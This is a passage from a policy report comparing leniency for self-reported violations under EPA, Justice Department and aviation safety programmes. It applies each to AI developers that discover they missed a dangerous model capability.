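New owners get better terms under a 2008 policy, because EPA wants buyers to examine what they have just bought. Within nine months of the purchase, the buyer must report the violation or agree on an audit schedule with EPA. It must not have run the facility before the purchase or been able to prevent the violation. EPA then waives the penalty for any economic benefit from before the sale and, if the buyer fixes the problem promptly, for the benefit of delaying capital spending. In the filter example, a buyer that met the conditions and bought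 the facility six months before the filter was installed would owe only the $15,000 in running costs it saved in those six months. EPA can still pursue the seller.

### Enforcement since late 2025

EPA still lists the same nine conditions under the current administration, but its general enforcement has become gentler. On 5 December 2025 the acting head of EPA's enforcement office, Craig Pritzlaff, instructed staff to put "compliance first". According to Sidley's *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (2025), his memo tells them to seek the quickest and cheapest route to compliance instead of defaulting to long enforcement cases. It includes incentives for voluntary audits and self-disclosure among the tools to use.

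Law firms have recommended the audit policy to their clients since then. Butler Snow's *EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity For Regulated Entities* (2026) advises companies in Tennessee to report violations while EPA still takes this approach. Reporting soon makes sense because the federal protection is discretionary and can change with the administration, as Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits* points out.

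It is less clear that companies need the discount now, since it only helps a company that would otherwise expect EPA to find the violation and fine it. Crowell's *Aligning With EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy* notes that some analysts see less accountability in the new approach. In September, the Society of Environmental Journalists carried a harsher judgement, headlined *Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (2026). If the critics are right, a company that finds a violation might reasonably fix it without reporting it.

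### The 1991 search for hidden chemical hazards

Most reports under the audit policy concern late paperwork, which has little in common with a dangerous capability in an AI model. An earlier EPA programme is a closer precedent because it dealt with companies that had evidence of danger and had not reported it.

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell EPA immediately about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk. The requirement arose from concern that manufacturers were slow to disclose dangers. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

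By 1991 EPA believed that some companies were finding tumours in animal studies, weighing those studies against other evidence, deciding that the overall risk was low and reporting nothing. EPA objected that the law requires reporting once the evidence reasonably supports a finding of risk, usually well before there is proof, and that companies should report certain serious effects without further evaluation. Some companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation, which EPA denied. They also complained that the very high penalties discouraged them from reviewing old studies.

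EPA made companies a one-time offer in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that registered would search its files and submit every study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million in total. In return, EPA would make no further claim for late reporting of those studies. EPA said it intended to pursue violations by companies that did not register. Because the payments were fixed, a company could work out what it would owe before it signed.

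The cap also made additional studies free once a company had submitted 67 human studies or 167 others. That suited EPA, which wanted the data, but it also gave companies a reason to send in everything. Companies had another reason to do so because ordinary penalties applied if they decided a study was not reportable and EPA later disagreed. For example, if the ordinary penalty was $100,000 and EPA was sure to check, paying $6,000 to submit a doubtful study would make sense whenever the chance that EPA would call it reportable was above 6%.

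Within three months EPA was warning against a "data dump", and it changed the programme after hearing from industry. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991), EPA promised a guide to what was reportable and moved the final deadline from October 1991 to February 1992. It also dropped a clause requiring companies to agree that each submission was a violation. Under the new wording a company neither admitted nor denied this, and all of its submissions together would count as one prior violation if it broke the same rule again. The changes suggest that companies cared about the legal consequences of admitting violations as well as how much they would pay.

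The Alumni Association reports that EPA has received over 20,000 substantial-risk submissions since 1977. That total includes every submission under the section, so it doesn't measure how many the 1991 offer added.

A later case shows that a cap can matter. Hewlett-Packard settled a 1998 complaint about its failure to notify EPA of a new chemical, and agreed to audit its other facilities with its liability for what the audits found capped at $600,000. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, the company paid the full $600,000 on top of an original fine of $112,750.

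AI developers can explain away bad results much as the chemical companies did. A developer that sees a worrying score can decide that the task was unrealistic, or that its safeguards would stop a real attacker, and file the result away. An offer like the one in 1991 could lead developers to report such results. It would do much less when a developer's tests failed to detect an ability, because the developer has no evidence of it until somebody runs a better test.

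### How the conditions would apply to a missed capability

Several of the audit policy's conditions would work for AI with little change. A developer can cooperate by handing over its test records, and it can prevent a recurrence by adopting the better test. It can realistically correct the problem within 60 days if the model runs on its own servers, where it can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't take back published weights. EPA has faced similar cases, such as waste that has already left the site, and it can still give the discount if the company prevents a repeat and does whatever else it can.

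The 21-day deadline would also work well, and it is stricter than anything the EU's Code of Practice requires at that stage. For Model M, the period would arguably start with the engineer's note about the better harness. The company could report a possible violation, run its biology tests and withdraw the report if the results were reassuring. EPA doesn't intend to routinely use withdrawn reports to start investigations, and a developer would need a similar assurance. This could lead to another data dump, because engineers at a large developer probably see surprising results every week.

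Other conditions fit AI less well. Outsiders can't easily inspect a factory, but anyone with an account can probe a model that is on sale, so someone else is much more likely to report a problem before the developer does. The bar on repeat violations is also harsh in a field where testing methods improve every few months. A careful developer could miss one ability this year and another next year, and its first report might disqualify the second from the discount.

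The endangerment exclusion is even harder to apply to AI. Selling a model that can help build a biological weapon, without the safeguards it needs, may well count as an imminent and substantial endangerment even if nobody has misused the model. Strict wording worked for EPA because it almost never had to apply the exclusion. An AI regulator with the same wording would have to decide whether the exclusion applies in its most important cases.

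Economic benefit is also difficult to calculate. An accountant could estimate what Model M's developer saved by going without the safeguards for six months. But if building them would have delayed the release by two months, the company also gained two months of sales and perhaps a lead over its competitors. Those gains could be worth far more than the savings, and EPA's reasoning about fair competition suggests that a regulator should try to recover them.

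The requirement that discovery be voluntary is the hardest of EPA's conditions to apply to AI developers. EPA can insist on it because a company that audits its factories is usually doing more than the law requires. But the AI Act and SB 53 already require the largest AI developers to do much of their important testing. If a regulator copied EPA's condition unchanged, a developer would get no discount when a scheduled biology test revealed an ability that an earlier test had missed, but could get a 75% discount if an engineer found the same ability by chance. The full discount would rarely be available, because it depends on systematic testing, and the law already requires most of that testing.

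Under the Clean Air Act, companies must check their compliance when they apply for certain permits, and EPA doesn't normally treat violations they find then as voluntary discoveries. It may make an exception if a company finds and reports the violation well before the application and for unrelated reasons. An AI regulator could likewise reward a developer that retests its model well before a scheduled update.

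EPA may also treat an audit as voluntary if the company had to do it only because it joined one of the agency's partnership programmes. The EU's Code is also voluntary, but the Act requires testing whether or not a developer signs the Code, so the regulator would have to decide which of the Code's tests go beyond the Act. Developers and regulators would probably argue about that in every case.

The 1991 chemical programme avoided the problem because EPA didn't require companies to have found anything voluntarily. The companies had broken a legal duty to report, and EPA reduced their penalties anyway. It could do this safely because it made the offer only once. A permanent discount for late reports, regardless of how companies found what they reported, would have given them less reason to report on time.

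## How does the US Justice Department treat companies that disclose their own misconduct?

The US Justice Department promises not to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates with the investigation and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as serious harm. The company still has to give up what it earned from the crime. The promise doesn't apply if the company already had a legal duty to report to the department, whereas EPA's 1991 chemical programme reduced penalties for companies that had broken a duty to report. The promise also covers only crimes, which excludes most of the ways an AI developer could miss a capability.

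Foreign-bribery prosecutors started the policy in 2016, and it spread to the whole Criminal Division in 2018, according to the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement* page. On 10 March 2026 the department extended it to every corporate criminal case it handles, except antitrust. The new policy replaces individual offices' separate policies, including the one for environmental crimes (Cleary Gottlieb, *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). EPA's promise not to recommend charges doesn't bind prosecutors, so a factory that reports pollution to EPA may need this policy too.

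### Three possible outcomes

The best outcome for a company is a declination, in which prosecutors decide not to bring charges even though they have a case. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) lists four conditions. The company must disclose the misconduct voluntarily, cooperate fully, and fix the problem promptly, and there must be no aggravating circumstances. It must also surrender its gains and compensate victims. The National Law Review notes that the department publishes its declinations under the policy, so a company can't keep one private.

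Under the May 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, on which the department based the current one, full cooperation requires a company to disclose every relevant fact that legal privilege doesn't protect, including facts about everyone involved, whatever their rank. The company starts with no cooperation credit and earns it step by step. To fix the problem, it must analyse the causes, discipline those responsible and their supervisors, and keep proper records, including messages sent through apps that delete them.

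An AI developer would have to hand over much the same records that show whether it missed a capability honestly, missed it through carelessness, or only pretended to miss it. Its engineers and managers could still be prosecuted, because the policy protects only companies. A separate pilot programme offers non-prosecution agreements to some people who report their own part in a corporate crime.

Aggravating circumstances include the seriousness of the offence, the harm it caused, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was inside the company, and the company's criminal record. For that record, the 2025 version of the policy counted only similar misconduct that had led to a criminal case or settlement within the past five years. The 2026 version counts any criminal case or settlement from that period, and similar misconduct from any time. Prosecutors can still decline to charge after weighing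 these circumstances against the company's disclosure, cooperation and efforts to fix the problem. EPA's rule is more rigid because it makes any violation that may have created a serious danger ineligible for the discount.

A company can narrowly miss a declination because its good-faith report didn't count as voluntary, or because aggravating circumstances call for a criminal settlement. If it cooperated and fixed the problem, prosecutors will normally offer a non-prosecution agreement, a promise not to charge the company as long as it meets the agreement's terms. The agreement lasts less than three years and doesn't require a compliance monitor, an outsider who checks on the company. The fine is 50 to 75% below the low end of the federal Sentencing Guidelines range. Prosecutors can withhold this offer if the aggravating circumstances are particularly egregious or there are several of them.

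In all other cases prosecutors choose the form of the settlement, and the fine can fall by no more than 50%. Suppose the guidelines give a range of $40 million to $80 million for a company that earned $30 million from its crime. (These figures are invented.)

| Outcome | Who gets it | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declination | A company that meets all four conditions | None, but it gives up the $30 million |
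| Non-prosecution agreement | A company that cooperated and fixed the problem, but whose report wasn't voluntary or whose case had aggravating circumstances | $10 million to $20 million |
| Ordinary resolution | Everyone else, including a company that stayed silent until prosecutors found out | $20 million or more |

Forfeiture and compensation can come on top of the fine in the lower two rows.

The 2025 version gave every company in the middle row the full 75% reduction, which would have made the fine $10 million. Under the new range, a company in that row that gets the smallest reduction pays $20 million. A company that didn't report its misconduct but cooperated fully after being caught could pay the same. The company that reported still gets a more lenient agreement, but the policy no longer guarantees it a smaller fine.

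Steptoe's *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision* criticises the department for largely ignoring what disclosure costs and how likely the government was to find the misconduct anyway. The law firm notes that internal investigations regularly cost millions of dollars. For a company facing a modest fine and little chance of discovery, disclosure could cost more than it saves, even if the department were certain not to prosecute.

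Companies should now get an answer sooner than they used to. The policy tells prosecutors to decide whether a company is eligible and inform it "as soon as practicable". In February 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan had gone further for financial crimes, offering a conditional declination letter within two to three weeks of a report. Cleary Gottlieb considers it unclear whether they can still do this. The department announced its first declination under the new policy, for the French medical device company Balt SAS, within two weeks of adopting it (McCullough, Moss and Moore, 2026, *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*).

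### What makes a disclosure voluntary

A company that comes forward on its own initiative may still fail the department's test for voluntary disclosure. The 2025 version of the test has five parts, and the 2026 version keeps the requirement with some changes to who may receive the report.

The deadline for reporting is "a reasonably prompt time" after the company becomes aware of the misconduct, and the company has to prove that it reported in time. The department encourages companies to report before they finish their own investigations. EPA's 21-day deadline is much easier to plan around. *What the Enforcement Record Says About 'Timely' Disclosure* (Gaskin, 2026) examined nine cases in which companies received credit for timely disclosure and found a measurable time window in only two.

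*The department doesn't already know.* A report about something prosecutors have already heard about doesn't count, apart from the whistleblower exception below.

The company must report before there is an imminent threat of disclosure or of a government investigation. A developer that calls prosecutors after a journalist asks about leaked test results is probably too late. But prosecutors seem to apply this condition less strictly than its wording suggests. In several of the cases Gaskin examined, the company received credit even though a whistleblower, a press report or another investigation had revealed the misconduct first.

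To qualify, a company must report to an appropriate criminal office of the department, although a good-faith report to another part of the department also qualifies. Reports made only to federal regulators, state governments or civil enforcement agencies generally don't. A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* (2026) adds that a good-faith report to one of these bodies may qualify "if appropriate under the circumstances". If the report doesn't qualify, prosecutors may count it only as evidence of cooperation or repair.

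*The company had no prior duty to disclose.* In the 2025 text, this means a duty to disclose the misconduct to the Justice Department. An older Justice Department policy on tax crimes lists regulations, contracts and earlier settlements with the department as possible sources of such a duty. The department presumably doesn't want to reward a company for disclosing what it already had to disclose.

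### When a whistleblower reports first

A company normally loses its chance of a declination once an employee reports the misconduct to prosecutors, because the department then already knows about it. In 2024 the department made an exception, which set its first official deadline for self-reporting, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Announces Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program and Introduces 120-Day Window*. If an employee reports both internally and to the department, the company can still earn a declination by reporting within 120 days of the internal report and meeting the other conditions.

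Suppose an employee reports misconduct to the compliance office on 1 March and to prosecutors on 10 March. The company has until 29 June at the latest to report it to prosecutors itself. Since the 2026 revision it must also report "as soon as reasonably practicable", so a company that understood the problem in April and waited until June might lose the declination. The exception wouldn't apply if the employee went only to prosecutors.

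The department pays awards to some whistleblowers, and employees who report internally first can still qualify if they give the department the same information within 120 days, according to Bloomberg Law. The employee and the company therefore have the same 120 days to report, and the company can't assume that a worried employee will stay quiet. The award programme covers only certain kinds of corporate crime, and an AI developer's false claims about its tests might not be covered.

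### Leniency for a developer that had to report anyway

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already require some reports from AI developers. Under a literal reading of the 2025 wording, those duties wouldn't stop a developer's disclosure from counting as voluntary, because the developer would owe the reports to California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office, not to the Justice Department. A prosecutor who takes the old tax policy's broader view could argue that a report required by regulation isn't voluntary, whoever receives it. The literal reading seems more likely to prevail, since the department chose the narrower wording later, for its main policy.

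But a developer that reports only to state or European regulators generally doesn't qualify for the department's leniency. Federal prosecutors could also learn of the report before the developer comes to them. A developer that fears prosecution should therefore tell the department at about the same time as it tells the regulator.

If Congress required developers to notify the Justice Department itself, a developer that complied would ordinarily no longer qualify for a declination. It could still get the non-prosecution agreement, which covers good-faith reports that don't count as voluntary. The reward for reporting on time would then be smaller, so Congress would have to rely mainly on the threat of punishment to get developers to meet the deadline.

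Much would depend on what the law required the developer to disclose. If it required only a notice that a model can help with biological weapons, admitting that managers had known this for a year and lied about it could still be voluntary. Prosecutors would have to accept the distinction between the notice and the admission, and a notice that left out what managers had known might itself be misleading.

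EPA and the Justice Department both require voluntary action, but at different steps. EPA requires the company to have found the violation voluntarily, and a company that was legally required to report it can still get the penalty discount. The Justice Department requires voluntary reporting, though it can still decline to prosecute if a mandatory audit uncovered the crime. A regulator that adopted both tests would exclude developers that must test their models and report what they find, which are the developers under the heaviest AI duties.

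### When a missed capability could be a crime

Missing a capability through an honest mistake isn't a crime, and missing one through carelessness ordinarily isn't either. Neither the European fines for negligence nor the civil penalties in SB 53 are criminal. In most cases of a missed capability, federal prosecutors therefore have no charges to decline, so this policy offers no reassurance to a developer worried about its weak tests.

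However, a developer's statements about its tests can be criminal. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A developer might break this law by telling a federal agency that its model was below a threshold after its own tests had shown otherwise. It might commit fraud by telling customers or investors the same lie to get their money. A developer that believed its model was below the threshold would have committed neither crime, even if better tests later proved it wrong.

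It is difficult to prove that a developer knew its statement was false, because people can reasonably disagree about what test results show. When Model M's engineer writes her note about the better harness, the managers learn only that the biology tests may be wrong. If they hide the note and tell a federal agency that Model M is below the threshold, they could argue that they still believed it. They would have a much weaker defence if they told the agency that nobody at the company had raised doubts about the tests.

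Suppose they say that to win a federal contract. Six months later, a new head of compliance finds the note and persuades the board to report to prosecutors within weeks. Whether that is prompt depends on whether the company became aware when she found the note or when the managers read it. Prosecutors might also treat senior managers' involvement as an aggravating circumstance. The company could reasonably hope for a declination, which would require it to give up its gains from the contract, but a non-prosecution agreement seems at least as likely.

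Neither outcome would protect the company from other federal, state or foreign authorities, which the department cannot bind (Subject to Inquiry, 2025). The confession could also help the European Commission prove an intentional infringement, because it would show that the company kept selling Model M after a warning. The company could avoid an American fine and still face a European one of up to 60 million euros, so a lawyer would want to consider both before contacting either authority.

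### The race between cartel members

The policy leaves antitrust crimes out because the Antitrust Division has had its own leniency programme since 1978. *Leniency Program FAQ Updates* (2017), by Ann O'Brien, then an official of the division, dates the modern corporate version to 1993 and a policy for individuals to 1994. The programme is for cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. Only the first company or individual to report the cartel can avoid prosecution, according to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*.

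A company must do more than report first to receive leniency from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The law-firm memo *DOJ Antitrust Division Updates Leniency Policy Highlighting Prompt Reporting Requirement* explains that the company itself must confess, not just some of its executives. It must also keep cooperating, make its best efforts to compensate victims, and prove that it reported promptly. The division added the promptness rule in 2022, so a company can no longer hold back its evidence until the cartel starts to collapse.

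A company that isn't ready to make a full report can ask for a marker, which holds its place in line for leniency while it investigates. JD Supra reports that the division advises companies to ask at the first sign of wrongdoing, even if they aren't certain that any occurred. The company must give its name, and the marker covers only the conduct it describes. If the division has already heard about a cartel but lacks enough evidence to convict the applicant, the applicant may still get leniency but has no automatic right to it.

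The programme works by making each cartel member afraid that another will confess first. If a company expects a $100 million fine if caught, and thinks the authorities have a 10% chance of catching it unaided, staying silent has an expected cost of $10 million. If it also thinks there is a 50% chance that another member will confess first, the expected cost rises to $55 million. The fine and the authorities' search effort are the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from another member with good evidence having a strong reason to hand it over.

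### Who could race an AI developer?

An AI developer that misses a capability usually has no accomplice. Its competitors didn't take part in its tests and have no penalty of their own to escape by reporting the mistake. A rule that rewards the first company to report would therefore do little, because no one else would be trying to report before the developer did.

A weaker race could arise when somebody publishes a better way to test models. If one developer reports that a new harness revealed a missed capability, the regulator would naturally ask other developers whether they have tried it. They would have a reason to check their own models quickly, though they could not hand over evidence against one another.

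Whistleblowers are a closer substitute for rival conspirators, and the Antitrust Division launched its first whistleblower rewards programme in July 2025. Krotoski and Sidhu (2025), in *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*, observe that cartel cases now start with employees as well as companies. Employees of an AI developer could likewise report managers who falsely claimed that earlier tests had missed a capability, because several engineers would usually have seen the concealed result. But an employee can only report what somebody at the company already knows or suspects. If nobody ran the right test, whistleblower rewards won't reveal the capability, and they might even make managers less willing to run tests that could produce a damaging document.

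Outside evaluators can find abilities that the developer never noticed, so they are better suited to catching honest and careless misses. How much pressure they put on a developer to report first depends on whether they are free to report what they find. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its write-up on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that could go straight to a regulator would create much more pressure. But a developer could respond by giving evaluators less access, unless the law required it to let them in.

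Something like a marker could be useful even without a rival. Model M's developer could use one to tell a regulator about the engineer's suspicion and hold its place ahead of any outsider while it spent a few weeks running the biology tests. The regulator would need to set a firm deadline, or developers could file a marker for every odd result and never finish the tests.

### The Super Intelligence Task Force

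On 5 November 2026 the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its criminal and civil work on advanced AI. Its founding memo of 13 October lists six tasks, one of which is to write guidance on prosecuting unlawful AI-related conduct and judging companies' compliance measures, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche or his deputies will chair it. Except in an emergency, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open AI investigations, bring charges or settle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

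The memo is mostly about those who misuse AI, such as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and much less about developers with weak tests. The task force must advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", so it seems unlikely to press for new reporting duties. But ExecutiveGov reports that Stephen Weiss, a leader of the task force, said the department wants better regular reports on AI's risks and will push companies to maintain their own controls on what their systems do.

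Prosecutors already ask about AI when they judge a company's compliance programme. In September 2024 the department updated its handbook to have them consider whether the company has assessed the risks of the technology it uses (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*, 2024). New guidance could extend this to companies that build AI, and explain whether a notice to a state AI regulator can count as a voluntary disclosure to prosecutors. Until then, a developer has to apply a general policy on corporate crime to its own case and make sure it tells the right office.

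## What does aviation safety reporting protect, and whom?

The best-known aviation reporting scheme in the United States protects individuals, mostly pilots, who report safety problems and their own mistakes. A pilot who reports within ten days and meets three other conditions avoids a fine or suspension, although the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can still find that she broke the rules. Her report goes to NASA, which has no power to punish her. The Justice Department's policy, by contrast, can spare a company while prosecutors charge its employees. Airlines and their staff have separate reporting programmes, and the one for airlines is a closer match for an AI developer.

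### A near miss that few pilots heard about

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, and the FAA knew about the incident, but according to NASA, there was no generally accepted way to get such a warning to everyone else in time.

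In the spring of 1975, the FAA started a reporting programme that offered to waive discipline for people who reported incidents and for others involved in them, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and reckless flying. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces part of pilots' distrust of the offer to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. That study had also promised immunity at first. When the promise was withdrawn after about a year, the number of reports collapsed, and so did the study.

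The FAA then asked NASA, whose researchers were already studying human error in flying, to collect and analyse the reports as an "honest broker". The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, and the number of reports rose roughly tenfold. The FAA had already been offering a waiver, so the change of recipient probably explains much of the increase. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also began to recommend the programme around then, though largely because NASA was running it. By 1979 NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, where the programme's designers had expected 2,000.

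### The 1979 fight over immunity

Under the original terms, one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident, including people who hadn't filed it. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and it had to drop the case if one did or if it missed the deadline.

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver and keeping only the confidentiality. He argued that reporters didn't need anything more because NASA had shown it could protect their names. The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the waiver had blocked another 116. Bond also complained that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

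Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases failed because the FAA didn't or couldn't ask NASA within 45 days. He attributed another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. NASA's managers checked a sample of the FAA's queries and found a matching report for only 175 of about 3,300. These figures suggest that the waiver did less damage than Bond claimed, though both sides had an interest in the answer.

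Abolishing the waiver could also have discouraged reports from people who had done nothing wrong. About 97% of reports didn't concern enforcement matters, but a pilot often can't tell whether she has broken a rule. Without protection, the safe choice when in doubt is to keep quiet.

The two sides' compromise took effect on 1 July 1979. Since then the waiver has covered only the person who files the report, and she must prove that she filed on time. The FAA can investigate fully and record a violation. It also added a regulation banning the use of the reports as evidence.

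William Reynard, who directed the system in the 1990s, thought the broader waiver would eventually have brought down the whole programme. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he distinguishes two promises an authority can make. *Use immunity* means that it won't use a person's report against her. *Transactional immunity* means that it won't punish her for the incident, even if it learns about it another way. Reynard considered use immunity essential but thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity.

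The system has received over 2.3 million reports and gets more than 10,000 in a typical month. Online filing and the growth in air traffic must account for some of that volume, but the narrower waiver clearly didn't stop people from reporting.

### From the form to the receipt

Suppose a pilot misreads her instruments and flies 500 feet below her assigned altitude. Nobody is hurt. Her report goes through these steps:

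1. She completes NASA's form, online or on paper. It includes an identification strip with her name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. These reports go out with the names still on them.
3. An analyst with aviation experience reads the report and may phone her for more detail. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA warns the FAA and others without identifying her.
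4. NASA stamps the date on the strip and returns it to her as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and it deletes anything else that could identify her or the people she names.
5. If the FAA learns of the deviation from another source, such as a controller, it can open a case. It may not use her report, but she can produce the strip to claim the waiver.

The strip doesn't clear her. The FAA can still find that she violated the regulations, and that finding goes on her record. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also known as Advisory Circular 00-46F, the agency then imposes neither a civil penalty nor a suspension if:

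- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate"
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly
- the FAA has not found her in violation of the aviation statute or regulations in the five years before the incident
- she proves that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

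In practice, a pilot can use the waiver about once every five years, because each waived penalty leaves a finding that blocks another waiver. NASA still cited this version of the circular as current in April 2026.

The ten-day limit would be awkward for an AI developer because of the words "should have". If nobody could reasonably have known about the ability earlier, the ten days would start when the better test revealed it. If the developer missed it through carelessness, a regulator could argue that it should have known on the day it released the model, in which case its report would be late however quickly it acted after the discovery.

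### Coffee cups and wrong airports

Most of the litigation concerns the word "inadvertent". In July 1979, the captain of a Western Airlines flight to Sheridan, Wyoming, landed instead at the smaller airport in Buffalo, Wyoming, and realized his mistake when the nose wheel sank into the ground beyond the runway. He had over 12,000 hours of experience and a clean record. The FAA suspended him for 60 days, and he argued that the waiver should apply because he hadn't meant to land there.

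Pilots who report their own violations can have the penalty waived only if the violation was inadvertent. In *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a violation can fail this test even if it wasn't deliberate. Everyone agreed that the pilot hadn't deliberately landed at the wrong airport. But he had chosen not to study the chart properly, not to confirm the airport with his navigation aids, and to let the first officer land the plane when company rules required him to do it himself. The judges compared this to spilling coffee. Someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup acts inadvertently, but someone who balances it on the edge of a table does not, even if he never wanted it to fall. Likewise, a pilot who misreads an altimeter qualifies for the waiver, but one who chooses not to look at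 it doesn't.

Pilots have to prove that they qualify for leniency, and experience can count against them. The D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a finding against a pilot who had twice entered an air defence zone without authorisation. He knew the zone well, and both times his transponder worked once he was told to switch it to the right channel. The aviation lawyers at Shackelford describe another case in which the NTSB found a pilot's conduct neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

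The Fifth Circuit was more forgiving in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016). Richard Boeta had flown a small jet through airspace that requires special authorisation because planes fly closer together there than usual. A company had given up the authorisation for that aircraft four months earlier without telling him, and he hadn't checked. The NTSB decided that he had *chosen* not to check. The court disagreed because no regulation required him to look at the paperwork before each flight, and it cancelled his 60-day suspension. One judge dissented. Boeta knew that the flight's dispatch sheet hadn't come from the company that had held the authorisation, so he had good reason to wonder whether the authorisation still applied.

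These cases fit missed capabilities well. A developer that tests with the best known methods and fails to find an ability resembles the pilot who misreads her altimeter. One that leaves out tools its own customers have resembles the person who balances a coffee cup on the edge of a table. But every test plan consists of choices, including how many attempts to run, so the coffee-cup test, taken literally, would exclude almost every developer from leniency. The *Boeta* approach is more workable because it depends on whether a rule required the step the developer left out.

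Under that approach, though, vaguer testing rules make it easier for a developer to call weak tests inadvertent. A regulator that wanted to use this wording would first have to write fairly specific testing duties.

The *Boeta* dissent is the better guide to conduct after the first warning. Once Model M's managers have read the engineer's note about the better harness, they have reason to doubt the original tests. If they keep selling the model without checking, it would be hard to call that inadvertent.

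### The programmes for airlines and their staff

Companies can't use the NASA waiver to escape their own fines. The FAA has a separate Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program for them. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), or Advisory Circular 00-58B, the agency sent a company a letter of correction instead of seeking a civil penalty if the company met five conditions:

- It notified the FAA immediately after detecting the violation and before the agency had learned of it by other means.
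- The violation was inadvertent.
- The violation raised no reasonable question about whether the company was qualified to operate.
- The company immediately stopped whatever was causing the violation.
- It had developed, or was developing, a "comprehensive fix" that satisfied the FAA, including a later audit of itself to check that the fix had worked.

"Immediately" ordinarily meant within 24 hours of discovery, compared with EPA's 21 days. An airline's written report was due ten working days later. The FAA was more flexible than EPA in other respects. It decided case by case whether to cover a repeated violation, and it would accept a disclosure about something its own inspectors had seen during a joint audit that the company had volunteered for. It also protected companies' submissions from public release. But the circular offered no leniency to companies that had missed a legal deadline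 for reporting failures and defects.

The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) page lists Advisory Circular 00-58C, which replaced the 2009 text, as active since 1 July 2024. Aircraft manufacturers have had their own procedure since the FAA's *AC 00-68* (2016). They are arguably the closest equivalent of AI developers, because they design a product and must convince a regulator that it is safe.

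The Aviation Safety Action Program is for staff such as pilots, mechanics and dispatchers. The FAA's current circular, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), covers repair stations as well as airlines. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, the airline, the FAA and a labour organisation typically form a committee that reviews employees' reports. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no enforcement action against the employee, who may have to do extra training. The committee can accept some late reports, and according to the guide *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)*, lateness doesn't matter if the report is the only source of the information.

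| | Reporting System (NASA) | Voluntary Disclosure | Safety Action Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Any individual | Airlines and other regulated companies | Employees of participating companies |
| Who receives it | NASA | FAA | Committee of company, FAA and union |
| What the reporter gains | No fine or suspension, but the finding stands | Letter of correction instead of a fine | No FAA enforcement action |
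| Time limit | 10 days | Ordinarily 24 hours (2009 text) | Committee has discretion |
| Current circular | 00-46F | 00-58C | 120-66C |

The company and staff programmes work together. If the FAA learned of a company's violation through an employee's report to the committee, it could still accept the company's disclosure and could allow more than 24 hours for the report to reach the right managers. But the arrangement depends on decent relations between the three parties. The pilots' association AOPA reported in 2009 that US Airways, Delta and American Airlines had suspended their staff programmes over labour disputes, although Delta had since restored its programme.

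### When the company confesses and the pilot pays

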